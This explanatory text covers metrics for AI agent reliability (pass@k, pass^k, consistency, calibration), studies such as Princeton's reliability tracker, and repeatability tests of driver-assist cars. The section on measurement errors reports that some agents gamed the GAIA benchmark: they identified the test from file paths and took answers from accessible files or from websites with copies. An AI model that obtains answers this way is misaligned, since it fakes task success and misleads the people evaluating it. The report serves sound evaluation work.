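Suppose that a system solves a particular task with probability $p$ on each run. Testers use two scores for a series of $k$ runs. *pass@k* is the probability of at least one success, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ runs succeed:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

The tester calculates each score separately for each task, then averages across tasks. pass@k suits work where someone can recognise a good result and discard the rest, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. pass^k suits work where every run must succeed, such as an agent that handles the same kind of refund for many customers.

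*Outcome consistency* measures how steadily the system succeeds or fails, whichever it does. Over $T$ tasks with success rates $p_1$ to $p_T$, it is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

A task that the system always or never solves contributes 1. A task it solves half the time contributes 0, and one it solves 80% of the time contributes 0.36.

Two agents that both average 60% can vary differently from run to run. A steady agent always solves the same six tasks in every ten and never the other four, while an erratic agent solves each task with probability 0.6.

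| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

These agents would have the same score in an accuracy table. An operator can give the steady agent the six kinds of task it handles and send the rest to a person. The operator can't divide tasks this way for the erratic agent, but if good results can easily be told from bad ones, the operator can run it five times and almost always find a good result.

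The table also shows why the tester has to calculate the scores task by task. Raising the overall average to the fifth power gives 8% for both agents, which is far too low for the steady one.

### What five runs can and cannot show

With only five runs, the erratic agent looks more consistent than it is. It will sometimes succeed on all five runs of a task, or fail on four of them, by luck, and the formula counts this as steadiness. If $\hat p$ is the success rate that the tester observes in K runs, the expected score for a task is

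$$E\left[(2\hat p-1)^2\right] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

For the erratic agent this is 0.04 + 0.192, or about 0.23, nearly six times the true value. Even an agent that tossed a coin on every task would score 0.2 on average. Twenty runs per task would lower the erratic agent's expected score to about 0.09. A tester who can't do that many runs can remove the bias by replacing the measured score $C$ with $(KC-1)/(K-1)$. For the erratic agent, this gives (5 × 0.232 − 1)/4 = 0.04.

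Five successes in a row are also weak evidence that a system can reliably solve a single task, because a system that solves it only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Bounding the rate of very rare failures takes far more runs, as a later section explains.

Runs of the same task tend to have similar results, which can widen the margin of error. Suppose that each agent attempts 30 tasks five times. A tester who treats the 150 runs as independent gets a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/150}$, or 4 percentage points. This is correct for the erratic agent, since its chance of success is the same on every task. But the steady agent's five runs of a task always agree, so it has only 30 independent results, and its standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/30}$, or about 9 percentage points.

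For both agents, the tester can get the right answer by averaging the runs of each task, finding the standard deviation of those task averages, and dividing it by the square root of the number of tasks. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) estimates the uncertainty of its consistency scores in the same way, from the spread across tasks. To compare two agents on the same tasks, the tester can apply the method to the difference between them on each task.

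This standard error describes how well the result would carry over to new tasks of the same kind. Extra runs on the same tasks do not reduce it for the steady agent, so a tester with money for 150 more runs should spend it on 30 new tasks. With very few runs, it may be better not to claim a margin of error between runs. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on operations research problems, reports three runs of one agent and presents their spread as a description rather than a confidence interval.

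### Fifteen agents, two benchmarks and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues' study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the broadest use of this protocol so far on general-purpose agents. It tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models' release dates range from March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) to May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). GAIA contains 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the right state. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

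Twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. It excludes safety because one catastrophic action in a hundred runs would barely change the average. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives the results for each agent.

| Measure | Range over 15 agents | Most accurate agent | Least accurate agent |
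|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% to 80.0% | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 to 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 to 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 to 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 to 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Steadiness of cost | 0.68 to 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Success kept after rewording | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Success kept under faults | 0.81 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
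| Calibration | 0.36 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 to 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on outcome consistency because it fails consistently. Low accuracy alone guarantees part of this score. True consistency would be 0.44 for an agent with a 16.7% chance of solving each task, and zero for an agent with a 50% chance. The agent with the lowest score on the dashboard, 0.55, has an accuracy of 50.3%. Outcome consistency therefore depends partly on accuracy, and is most useful for comparing agents that succeed about equally often.

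The rewording score has a different weakness, which is that it can miss changes on individual tasks. It divides the accuracy on reworded prompts by the accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it solved before and solve ten it failed before, the score is still a perfect 1. A tester should also count the tasks whose results changed.

Rewording still separates the agents better than faults do. Ten of the 15 keep at least 98% of their accuracy under faults, perhaps because so few faults reached them, while none keeps more than 96% after rewording. Rewording reduces accuracy more on GAIA than on τ-bench. In τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to one of a few possible tool calls, but on the open web a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different search.

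### The route and the bill

Two successful runs can take different routes, which matters to anyone who has to audit or undo an agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues compare routes with two scores. One compares only the mix of actions, and the other is based on how many actions must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one run into the other. Suppose one run is search, read, answer and another is read, search, answer. The runs score 1 on mix because they contain the same actions. They score only 0.33 on order because turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits.

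All 15 agents score higher for consistency in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions. The group concludes that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary in when they take them, and sees this as a limit of their planning. The conclusion may be right, but the comparison can't establish it, because the order score can never be higher than the mix score under the published definitions. Two runs with different mixes must also differ as sequences, while runs with the same mix can still differ in order. The size of the gap may still help to compare agents.

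An agent can give its tools different arguments from run to run, even when it calls the same tools in the same order. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 tasks and collected 1,140 records, or ten runs of each task per model. Agreement averaged 0.87 on the choice and order of tools, but 0.69 on the arguments. For a refund agent, an argument might be the refund amount or the account that receives it. A log that lists only tool names would not show such a difference.

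Resource use also varies between runs. The Princeton group divides the standard deviation of each task's cost, time or number of calls by its mean, then converts the result into a score with an exponential, so that identical resource use scores 1. The scores of 0.68 to 0.81 correspond to a typical spread of roughly 20% to 40% of the mean. Resource use varied more on GAIA, and for most models it varied even more on harder questions. A budget based on one run per task could easily be wrong by a third.

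Changing a task's surroundings can disrupt an agent far more than rewording its instructions. Raj and colleagues tested two older combinations of model and agent software, with three runs per prompt. Agreement in pass-or-fail results mostly stayed between 0.75 and 0.90 when they reworded the instructions. But when they switched a tool's data from JSON to XML, two common formats for structured data, one agent's accuracy fell to 0.1%. That agent, which used the model Kimi K2, kept producing XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags. Testing only rewordings would not have revealed this failure.

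Raj and colleagues also offer a formal test of whether a system is perfectly consistent. The test is less useful than it appears because, with pass or fail results, a single disagreement between runs already shows that the system is not perfectly consistent. Operators need to know how large the inconsistency is and which tasks it affects.

### Whether stated confidence is any use

If an agent's confidence scores show when it is likely to be wrong, a person can check those cases. *Calibration* measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate. For example, tasks with 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. To calculate it, the tester sorts the tasks into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual success in each band, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1. *Discrimination* measures whether successes get higher confidence than failures.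 To calculate it, the tester pairs every success with every failure and finds the share of pairs in which the success had higher confidence, usually counting ties as half. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5.

An agent can score well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose two agents each solve seven tasks in ten. A uniform agent reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5 because it reports the same confidence whether it succeeds or fails. An overconfident agent reports 95% on every success and 85% on every failure. It scores 0.71 on calibration and a perfect 1 on discrimination, so an operator who had noticed the pattern could catch all three failures by checking every task with reported confidence below 90%.

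The overall reliability score is based on the Brier score, not directly on either of these measures. The Brier score here is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for a success and 0 for a failure). The uniform and overconfident agents get almost equal scores, 0.79 and 0.78, although only the overconfident agent's confidence can help anyone find failures. Testers should therefore report calibration and discrimination separately.

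On the dashboard, calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93, and recent models do much better than older ones. Discrimination stays between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent gets four tasks in five right, but its discrimination is 0.54, which ties for the lowest score and is barely better than chance, so its confidence gives almost no indication of which tasks it got wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues find that discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, from a very low level, but has stagnated or worsened on GAIA. On τ-bench, setting aside the least confident answers did not improve most models' accuracy, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed modest gains. These estimates are also fragile because they rest on few failures. An agent that solves 80% of 26 tasks fails only about five.

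### When the measurement goes wrong

The Princeton group's published corrections to its own study show how easily repeated-run results can mislead. The original formula for outcome consistency divided a variance adjusted for small samples by the largest variance possible at the observed success rate. With five runs, this ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results. Subtracting it from 1 gave a negative number, which the software replaced with zero. A task the agent solved four times out of five therefore scored the same as one it solved twice. Four outside readers independently spotted the mistake.

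In effect, the old score was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The erratic agent would have scored about 0.09 under it, against 0.23 under the corrected formula. In *New Paper*, a post on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave scores from 0.30 to 0.75. The dashboard now shows 0.55 to 0.87. The rise comes partly from the corrected formula and partly from newer models and other fixes, so it can't be read as progress by the agents.

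The corrected formula is still biased upward because there are few runs. The Princeton group defends it as a description of the runs it observed, not an estimate of how the agents would behave over many more. That is legitimate, but an operator who wants to predict an agent's behaviour next month needs the estimate. Applying the adjustment from earlier in this section lowers the range from 0.55–0.87 to about 0.44–0.84, which widens the gaps between agents but leaves their order unchanged.

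The group also found three ways an agent could get GAIA's answers. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could open. The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could identify the test. Some agents went straight to websites with copies of the answers. An agent that copies the correct answer is right every time, so leaks can raise both accuracy and consistency.

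A missing piece of software made the agent fail on every Excel file. A fault like this lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency, because the agent fails the same tasks on every run. Reading the records of tasks with five identical results, including identical failures, would help a tester find both these faults and wrong answer keys. Wrong answer keys also distort confidence scores, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when its answer is marked wrong. When the group dropped the faulty airline tasks, calibration improved for most agents.

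Some results depend on a second AI system acting as a judge, and its verdicts also vary. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three runs of Claude Opus 4.5 as an evaluator all reached the same verdict only 76.3% of the time. The safety scores in the Princeton study also come from a judge, GPT-4o, which reads each record. Testers who use such a judge should run it several times on the same record so that they don't mistake its variation for the agent's.

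### Are the improvements really small?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. The dashboard's ranges, 63 points for accuracy and 0.18 for reliability, seem to support this, although the two scales are not comparable. Every agent scores at least 0.84 on robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, so that part had little room to rise.

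A fairer comparison is the proportion by which each shortfall shrinks. From the lowest score to the highest, the failure rate falls from 83% to 20%, a drop of about three quarters. The distance from perfect reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, a drop of more than half. Reliability still lags on this measure, but its improvement is too large to call "small".

The parts of the score also vary by very different amounts across the 15 agents. The Brier score runs from 0.43 to 0.84, while combined consistency, which averages outcomes, routes and costs, runs only from 0.69 to 0.84. An agent that reported 50% confidence on every task would get a Brier score of 0.75, and nine of the agents do worse. The six that do better are also the six most accurate and the six with the highest overall reliability. Accuracy and reliability therefore rise together across these agents, although the top six rank differently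 on each.

The study may also understate progress in consistency. The group could not set the temperature on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so these ran at their makers' default settings. Six of the 15 models ran this way, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the oldest models ran at a temperature of zero. Random sampling could therefore have hidden part of any real improvement in the newer models. Customers get the default settings, so the scores are realistic, but they don't isolate the effect of better models.

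The evidence for the claim is strongest on open-ended tasks. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced, even though the new models were clearly more accurate. Discrimination results on GAIA also support the claim, but calibration results and a newer experiment on a different kind of work contradict it.

In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 failures in cloud software and asked which component had caused each one. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol three times each, with two kinds of agent software. With the stronger model, the share of cases solved at least once (pass@3) rose by only 2 to 7 points. But the share solved on some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the share solved every time (pass^3) rose by at least 26 points. Most of the gain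 in accuracy came from cases that the weaker model had solved only sometimes and the stronger model solved every time.

Higher accuracy alone did not guarantee this result. One of the Sol agents averaged 87% on a single run. If it had solved every case with that same probability, about 34% of cases would still have shown mixed results over three runs. The comparison covers one narrow kind of work, and it sets a cheaper model against a better one from the same company rather than old models against new ones. Despite these limits, it is a clear counterexample to the idea that capability improves faster than consistency. It also fits poorly with the Princeton finding that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

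Luna, the weaker model, solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the same 90 cases in three runs with the coding agent Codex. With this much variation, a researcher who ran two competing methods once each could have ranked them in the wrong order.

Strong models are still inconsistent on harder work. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to work out what a circuit does by experimenting on its pins and then rebuild it, with two runs on each of 18 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on 27.8% of the tasks, and on 38.9% when the test included guidance on the circuit's function. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both on 33.3%, with or without the guidance. These results are five, seven and six tasks respectively, and the differences are too small to rank the models. Without the guidance, the two runs of a task differed by an average of about 15 or 16 points for both models. Two other models had much smaller gaps only because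 they scored close to zero on both runs, much like the least accurate agent in the Princeton study.

### Would a capable enough system make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that as long as agents make mistakes, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. They accept that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. This is an argument for simply making models more capable and letting reliability follow, but they call it practically empty because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

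The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because the difference between such agents shrinks long before accuracy reaches 100%. At 60% accuracy, pass^5 can be anywhere from 8% to 60%. At 99%, it can only be between 95% and 99%. Harder benchmarks don't change this for a company whose tasks stay the same, because its accuracy on those tasks can keep rising. The results from Bi and colleagues show how quickly inconsistency can fall on a fixed set of tasks.

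At 99% accuracy, it still matters which failures occur and how much harm they do. In their post, the three Princeton researchers estimate that reliability remains a separate concern in high-stakes autonomous work until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that handled 1,000 refunds a day at 99.9% accuracy would still get about one wrong daily, and its operator would want to know whether the error was a misspelt name or a payment to a stranger.

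The researchers acknowledge that if the trend in their scores continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That is a reasonable guess based on other kinds of engineering, but they couldn't test it with their data because no agent in the study is accurate enough.

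### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success on a task to how long the task takes a person. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The *80% time horizon* is defined the same way for an 80% chance, and is shorter.

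The 50% time horizon attracts most of the attention. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An operator who delegated 16-hour tasks based on this figure should expect about half of them to fail.

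The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon. If doubling a task's length halves the odds, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. If doubling the length cuts the odds by only 30%, the 80% horizon is just over an hour. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have 80% horizons that differ by a factor of almost four.

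The trends can differ too. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* interprets the 80% chart as showing near-stagnation after GPT-4, then rapid growth as companies expanded reinforcement learning, then a return to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model. This is one reader's interpretation, but it is a good reason to check both curves before assuming that dependable performance has grown as fast as the headline figure.

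Even the 80% horizon doesn't measure run-to-run variation. A model could reach 80% at a given length by solving the same 80% of tasks on every run, or by having an 80% chance of solving each task on any run. The share of tasks solved in all five of five runs (pass^5) would be 80% in the first case and about 33% in the second. An operator who plans to delegate tasks of that length still has to run the same tasks several times to find out which case applies.

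## Testing whether a vehicle repeats itself

A tester can give a language agent a fresh copy of its database before each run, but can't exactly reproduce the conditions on a road. The results will differ a little whatever the car does, so the tester has to work out how much of the variation comes from the driving system, how much from the choice of car, and how much from the test itself.

### A repeatability test on a track

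1. Describe the scenario in numbers and give each number a tolerance. For an approach to a stationary dummy car, these might be a speed of 15 metres per second give or take 0.3, a position within 20 centimetres of the lane centre, and almost no steering over the last 50 metres.
2. Decide what counts as a result, such as whether the car warned, whether it braked, and the time to collision when it did.
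3. Borrow several cars of the same model, year and hardware from different owners. Put the same software on all of them and block updates until the test ends.
4. Draw the order of the runs at random, and test every car on every day.
5. Restart the driving system before each run, and run each scenario at least ten times per car.
6. For each run, log the software version, time, light level, direction and height of the sun, temperature, and the car's actual speed and position.
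7. Repeat one reference scenario at the end of each day, and after any collision with the dummy, to check that nothing has shifted.

Tolerances keep the tester from attributing to the car differences that came from the approach. Under the two-second braking rule, the car brakes at 30 metres when it travels at 15 metres per second, and at 31 metres when it travels at 15.5. The braking distances differ even though the time to collision is two seconds on both runs. The tester should use only the approach data to decide which runs to reject, because someone who has just watched a car miss the dummy will look harder for a fault in that run.

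Testing the cars in random order protects the results against slow changes in conditions, such as the light. If one car runs from noon, another from two o'clock and another from four, the last car always drives when the sun is lowest, and no later calculation can separate the effect of the car from the effect of the light. Switching between cars takes longer but avoids this problem.

The pass mark matters as well. When the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began confirming that new models had forward collision warning, it required a timely warning in five of seven runs of each scenario. A car that warns in time on 70% of approaches would pass one such scenario about 65% of the time. The test is a reasonable way to confirm that a car has the feature, but passing is only weak evidence that the feature works consistently. Even a car that passes every one of five or ten runs may still fail occasionally,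 as the next section explains.

### Splitting the spread between cars and runs

In an invented example, a tester records how long each of three cars drives hands-free before it prompts the driver to hold the wheel. Over ten runs each, the cars average 20, 26 and 32 seconds, and each car's times have a standard deviation of 6 seconds.

The variance within a car is the square of 6, or 36. The variance of the three averages also happens to be 36, but not all of that reflects real differences between the cars. Even three identical cars would have slightly different averages by luck, with a variance of 36/10. Subtracting this leaves the part that belongs to the cars:

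$$s^2_{\text{within}} = 6^2 = 36 \qquad\qquad s^2_{\text{between}} = 36 - \frac{36}{10} = 32.4$$

These two numbers, called *variance components*, add up to 68.4, so differences between cars account for 47% of the total. If the waiting times roughly follow a bell curve, two runs of one car will differ by less than 17 seconds about 95% of the time (repeatability), and two runs of different cars by less than 23 seconds (reproducibility across cars).

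The components also show where to spend a testing budget. The standard error of the average for the whole model is

$$\sqrt{\frac{32.4}{\text{cars}} + \frac{36}{\text{cars} \times \text{runs per car}}}$$

Ten runs on each of three cars give a standard error of 3.5 seconds. A hundred runs on each of those cars only reduce it to 3.3 seconds, while three runs on each of ten cars reduce it to 2.1. Extra runs cannot make up for having too few cars, just as repeating the same tasks could not make up for having too few tasks in the language tests.

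Three cars are also too few to estimate the between-car variance precisely. The estimated standard deviation is 5.7 seconds, with a 95% interval from about 2 to about 38 seconds.

### Three Teslas on a highway and a track

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) of Duke University ran a test of this kind on three 2018 Model 3s, which they rented through a car-sharing service in March 2020. The same person drove all three, always between noon and 5 p.m., and locked and restarted the car before each run. Because Tesla's Autopilot is driver assistance, the researchers mainly tested whether each car would alert a distracted driver in time.

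In the highway test, each car drove an 8.4-kilometre stretch of Interstate 540 ten times at 113 km/h. The driver kept both hands off the wheel until a request to hold it appeared, wiggled the wheel until the request disappeared, and let go again. Each cycle counted as one observation.

The other tests took place on a closed track, with ten runs per car. In the lane-shift test, Autopilot drove at 40 km/h into a mock construction site, where seven cones blocked the right-hand lane and a solid yellow line led out of it. In the lane-departure test, the car travelled at 56 km/h on cruise control, without automatic steering, and the driver nudged the wheel to make the car drift towards the edge of the road. All three cars had emergency steering switched on, so they should have corrected the drift. In the curve test, the painted lane lines ended before two very sharp bends, and the driver ignored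 every request to take over.

| Test | What happened | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Cycles that ended in unsafe driving | 0 of 62 | 7 of 23 | 0 of 64 |
| Highway | Cycles that ended with Autopilot switching off | 1 of 62 | 1 of 23 | 3 of 64 |
| Lane shift | Runs in which the car failed to avoid the cones | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lane shift | Runs with an alarm | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
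| Lane departure | Runs with no alarm and no steering | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Curves | First alert about 37 metres into the curve | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Curves | First alert about 205 metres in | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Curves | First alert about 380 metres in | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The three cars performed worst on the lane departure test. In 14 of the 28 valid runs, the car neither sounded an alarm nor steered. In seven runs it only sounded an alarm, and in the other seven it did both. Each car responded in all three ways at least once, although the test was the same each time.

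Car 2 had the worst result, and it was perfectly repeatable. In the lane-shift test, it headed for the cones on every run and the driver had to steer away. Ten more runs of Car 2 would probably have shown nothing new, but a tester who had rented only Car 1 or Car 3 would have reported that the model always avoids the cones.

On the highway, Car 2 also swung from side to side in its lane and hit the rumble strips. The driver did not switch Autopilot back on after a failure or a shutdown, so eight of Car 2's ten drives ended early. The share of unsafe cycles, 7 of 23, understates the problem because a long, safe drive adds seven or eight good cycles to the count, while a drive that fails at once adds only one bad cycle. Counting by drive better reflects what an owner would experience.

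The cars performed best on the curve test, although it looked the hardest. All three stayed on the road without lane markings and came to a safe stop in all 30 runs. However, the time before they first alerted the driver varied greatly. In ten runs, the car drove for about 24 seconds into the unmarked curves before alerting the driver, whereas Tesla's documentation called for an alert within 0.4 seconds of losing the lane lines.

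Once the first alert appeared, the rest followed at nearly fixed intervals, as a hand-written timer would produce. The next warning came 10 seconds later, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a second, and the whole sequence took 15 seconds, except in one run where Car 2 skipped a stage. The decision to start the timer depended on how well the car's learned vision system was tracking the road, and where the same car made that decision could differ by more than 300 metres between runs. A vehicle can therefore be highly repeatable in its rule-based parts and erratic in its learned parts, so a tester has to measure each stage separately.

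A car can also behave consistently without meeting its specification. On the highway, the cars waited an average of 30 to 33 seconds between requests to hold the wheel, while Tesla's documentation gave about 25 seconds for that speed.

### Where averages mislead

In the curve test, half of Car 2's first alerts came much earlier than the zone where Car 1 and Car 3 usually gave theirs, and half came much later. Car 2's average was 209 metres into the curve, which is inside that zone even though none of its alerts were.

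The variance calculation fails here for the same reason. It compares averages, so it can miss cars that behave quite differently around a similar average. The three cars' average distances are 225, 209 and 273 metres, and the spread within each car is so large that chance alone would produce bigger differences between averages, so the estimated between-car component is zero. Yet Bauchwitz and Cummings found that the pattern of alert zones differed strongly between the cars, a difference that chance would produce with a probability of 0.0002. Plotting every run before calculating anything would reveal this immediately.

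### Which differences belong to the car?

Car 2 behaved differently from the other two cars, but it also ran a later software version in all its tests and had all-wheel drive and Tesla's newer computer chip. Car 3 ran one older version throughout, while Car 1 ran that version on the track and a different one on the highway. The cars were also tested on different days, and temperatures on the track days ranged from 17 to 29 °C. Nobody can tell from these results whether Car 2 did badly because of its software, its hardware, the conditions on its test days, or some defect of its own.

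The car's owner suggested that fast charging might also have contributed. He had noticed similar trouble on earlier software during the first hour or two after fast charging, and the testers had fast-charged the car shortly before both the highway and the track tests. A log that omitted charging would not have shown this possible link.

Only the track tests of Car 1 and Car 3 compare cars running the same software. Near the cones, Car 3 travelled about three metres further than Car 1 before sounding the alarm, or roughly a quarter of a second at that speed. Their other differences could easily be chance. For example, one car did not respond to three of ten lane departures, and the other did not respond to five of eight. The study is therefore weak evidence that cars with the same software differ from each other.

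The evidence for variation within a car is stronger, because each car's software and hardware stayed the same throughout its track tests. Light may explain part of this variation. The sky tended to be brighter in the five runs in which Car 2 gave its earliest alerts, but the result fell just short of statistical significance, and the camera that measured the brightness was automatically adjusting its exposure.

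Bauchwitz and Cummings acknowledge that the causes overlap, but argue that the differences matter anyway because certification ignores variation between cars of one model. They are right about buyers, since the owner of Car 2 had to live with its behaviour whatever the cause. But the cause matters a great deal to an engineer who has to repair the fault, or a regulator who has to decide whether to recall a software version or a batch of cameras. The failure rates were measured on software from the spring of 2020, so they don't show how often a Tesla fails today.

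### Do other cars vary as much?

The Duke group repeated the test the following year with a better-balanced design. Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022), in *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, tested three cars each of two 2021 models, which they call A and B. On a track, the cars drove at 64 km/h towards an inflatable pedestrian that crossed the road, 20 times with clear lane lines and 20 times with damaged ones.

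Model A never detected the pedestrian in 120 runs, so it was completely consistent but useless for this purpose. Model B showed the pedestrian on its display in 122 of 123 runs and braked in 103. Two of the three Model B cars each failed to brake only once, while the third, B3, failed in almost half of its runs. B3 also showed the pedestrian later. With clear lane lines, it did so at an average distance of 32 metres, compared with 59 and 61 metres for the other two cars, a delay of about a second and a half.

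The published averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate variance components for this distance. They appear here as standard deviations, in metres.

| Lane lines | Within a car | Between cars |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 19 | 16 |
| Damaged | 10 | 14 |

Results varied widely both between cars and between runs of the same car, so testing one car many times or many cars once would not have described Model B properly. The cars also varied more from run to run when the lines were clear, which should have been the easier condition. Cummings and colleagues suggest that a badly calibrated camera might explain differences between cars. That would fit B3, but they did not test it.

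The test setup probably exaggerated the variation in braking. The researchers timed the dummy to just clear the car's path even if the car did not slow down. A system that brakes only when it predicts a collision would therefore be close to its decision point on every run, and small differences could determine whether it braked. This does not excuse B3's late detections or the fact that each Model B car once accelerated while the dummy was in front of it. If the true rate of such acceleration is one run in 41, a ten-run test of one of these cars would miss it 78% of the time.

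The highway part of the study compared how often the cars alerted the driver to hold the wheel. Model B gave an alert every 34 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Model A averaged 52 seconds with a standard deviation of 24, but its intervals clustered around 35, 75 and 110 seconds, and Cummings and colleagues could not find the reason. The clusters are close to one, two and three times the same interval. A simple timer would produce this pattern if it sometimes restarted without showing an alert, for instance because a vibration of the wheel registered as the driver's hands. If so, the large standard deviation comes from occasional skipped alerts rather than an erratic timer. In eight trials, Model A drove for about four and a half minutes without an alert, which is ample time for a driver to stop paying attention.

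*Standardized Performance Evaluation of Vehicles with Automated Capabilities* (Basantis, Harwood and colleagues, 2020) covered more models but only one car of each. The team, working at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute with a grant from the US Department of Transportation, tested seven vehicles from model years 2015 to 2018, including two Teslas, a Cadillac and a Volvo. They ran each combination of conditions three times. The study can show differences between runs and between models, but not between two cars of the same model.

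*Developing a Standardized Performance Evaluation of Vehicles with Automated Driving Features*, a paper from the same project, scores each response from 1 (no reaction) to 5 (the car handles the obstacle by itself). The scores show how much a result depends on which function is active. With cruise control on, one vehicle scored 5 for a foam car that stuck out into its lane. When a driver steered the same vehicle straight at a foam car to test its emergency braking, it averaged 1.57. None of the seven vehicles reacted to a barrel-shaped traffic cone standing partly in the lane.

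The paper concludes that vehicles responded inconsistently to identical conditions, but its published scores are averages, which don't show how much the runs varied. A score of 3 could come from three runs that each scored 3, or from runs that scored 1, 3 and 5. The test drivers also intervened two or three seconds before impact, so a car that would have braked later counts as a failure. Anyone who repeats these tests should publish each run's result and when the driver intervened.

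More recent work found much steadier behaviour in a simpler function, forward collision warning. Harrington and Nagarajan (2025), in *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates*, report 148 tests of five Model 3s from model years 2018 to 2020. Over four calendar years, they drove the cars towards stationary targets at 56 to 129 km/h, by day and by night. During this time, Tesla switched from detection using cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors to cameras alone. They found that the warnings were consistent and repeatable across all tests and software versions.

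This doesn't contradict the Duke results, because a stationary vehicle straight ahead is a different problem from a missing lane line or a slow drift off the road. It is useful evidence that a learned system can behave consistently on a well-defined task, even after a major software change. But seven speeds, two lighting conditions, four kinds of target and two warning settings make 112 combinations, before counting cars and software versions, so the number of exact repeats must be small unless the tests left out most combinations. The claim of consistency also concerns the warnings. For automatic braking, the study reports strong deceleration in the tests where the brakes engaged, but this doesn't show how reliably they engaged.

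The regulator's own research found a similar difference between warnings and braking. In *Assessing the Effect of Test Target Offset on Forward Collision Warning*, Snyder, Forkenbrock and colleagues (2025) tested a Mercedes, a Nissan and a Volvo, with three runs per condition, and moved the dummy car to the left or right of the lane centre. The offset did not change the timing of the warnings, but it changed the timing of emergency braking in a different way for each car. With adaptive cruise control on, the offset had no apparent effect on braking. A tester should therefore not assume that a car with consistent warning times will also brake consistently.

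Snyder and colleagues published their report in September 2025, but the cars in it date from 2017 and 2018. The newest cars in any of these studies are the 2021 models in the second Duke study. Driving systems have since moved towards the large end-to-end networks described earlier, so none of these failure rates should replace a test of such a system. The studies' designs and mistakes are still useful. The section on release decisions covers whether a carmaker has to repeat such tests after each update.

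### Why a simulator can give two endings

In simulation, a tester can put the sun, the van and the car back exactly where they were, which nobody can do on a real road, and run the scenario a thousand times overnight. Even with the same starting conditions, one run can end in a near miss and the next in a collision.

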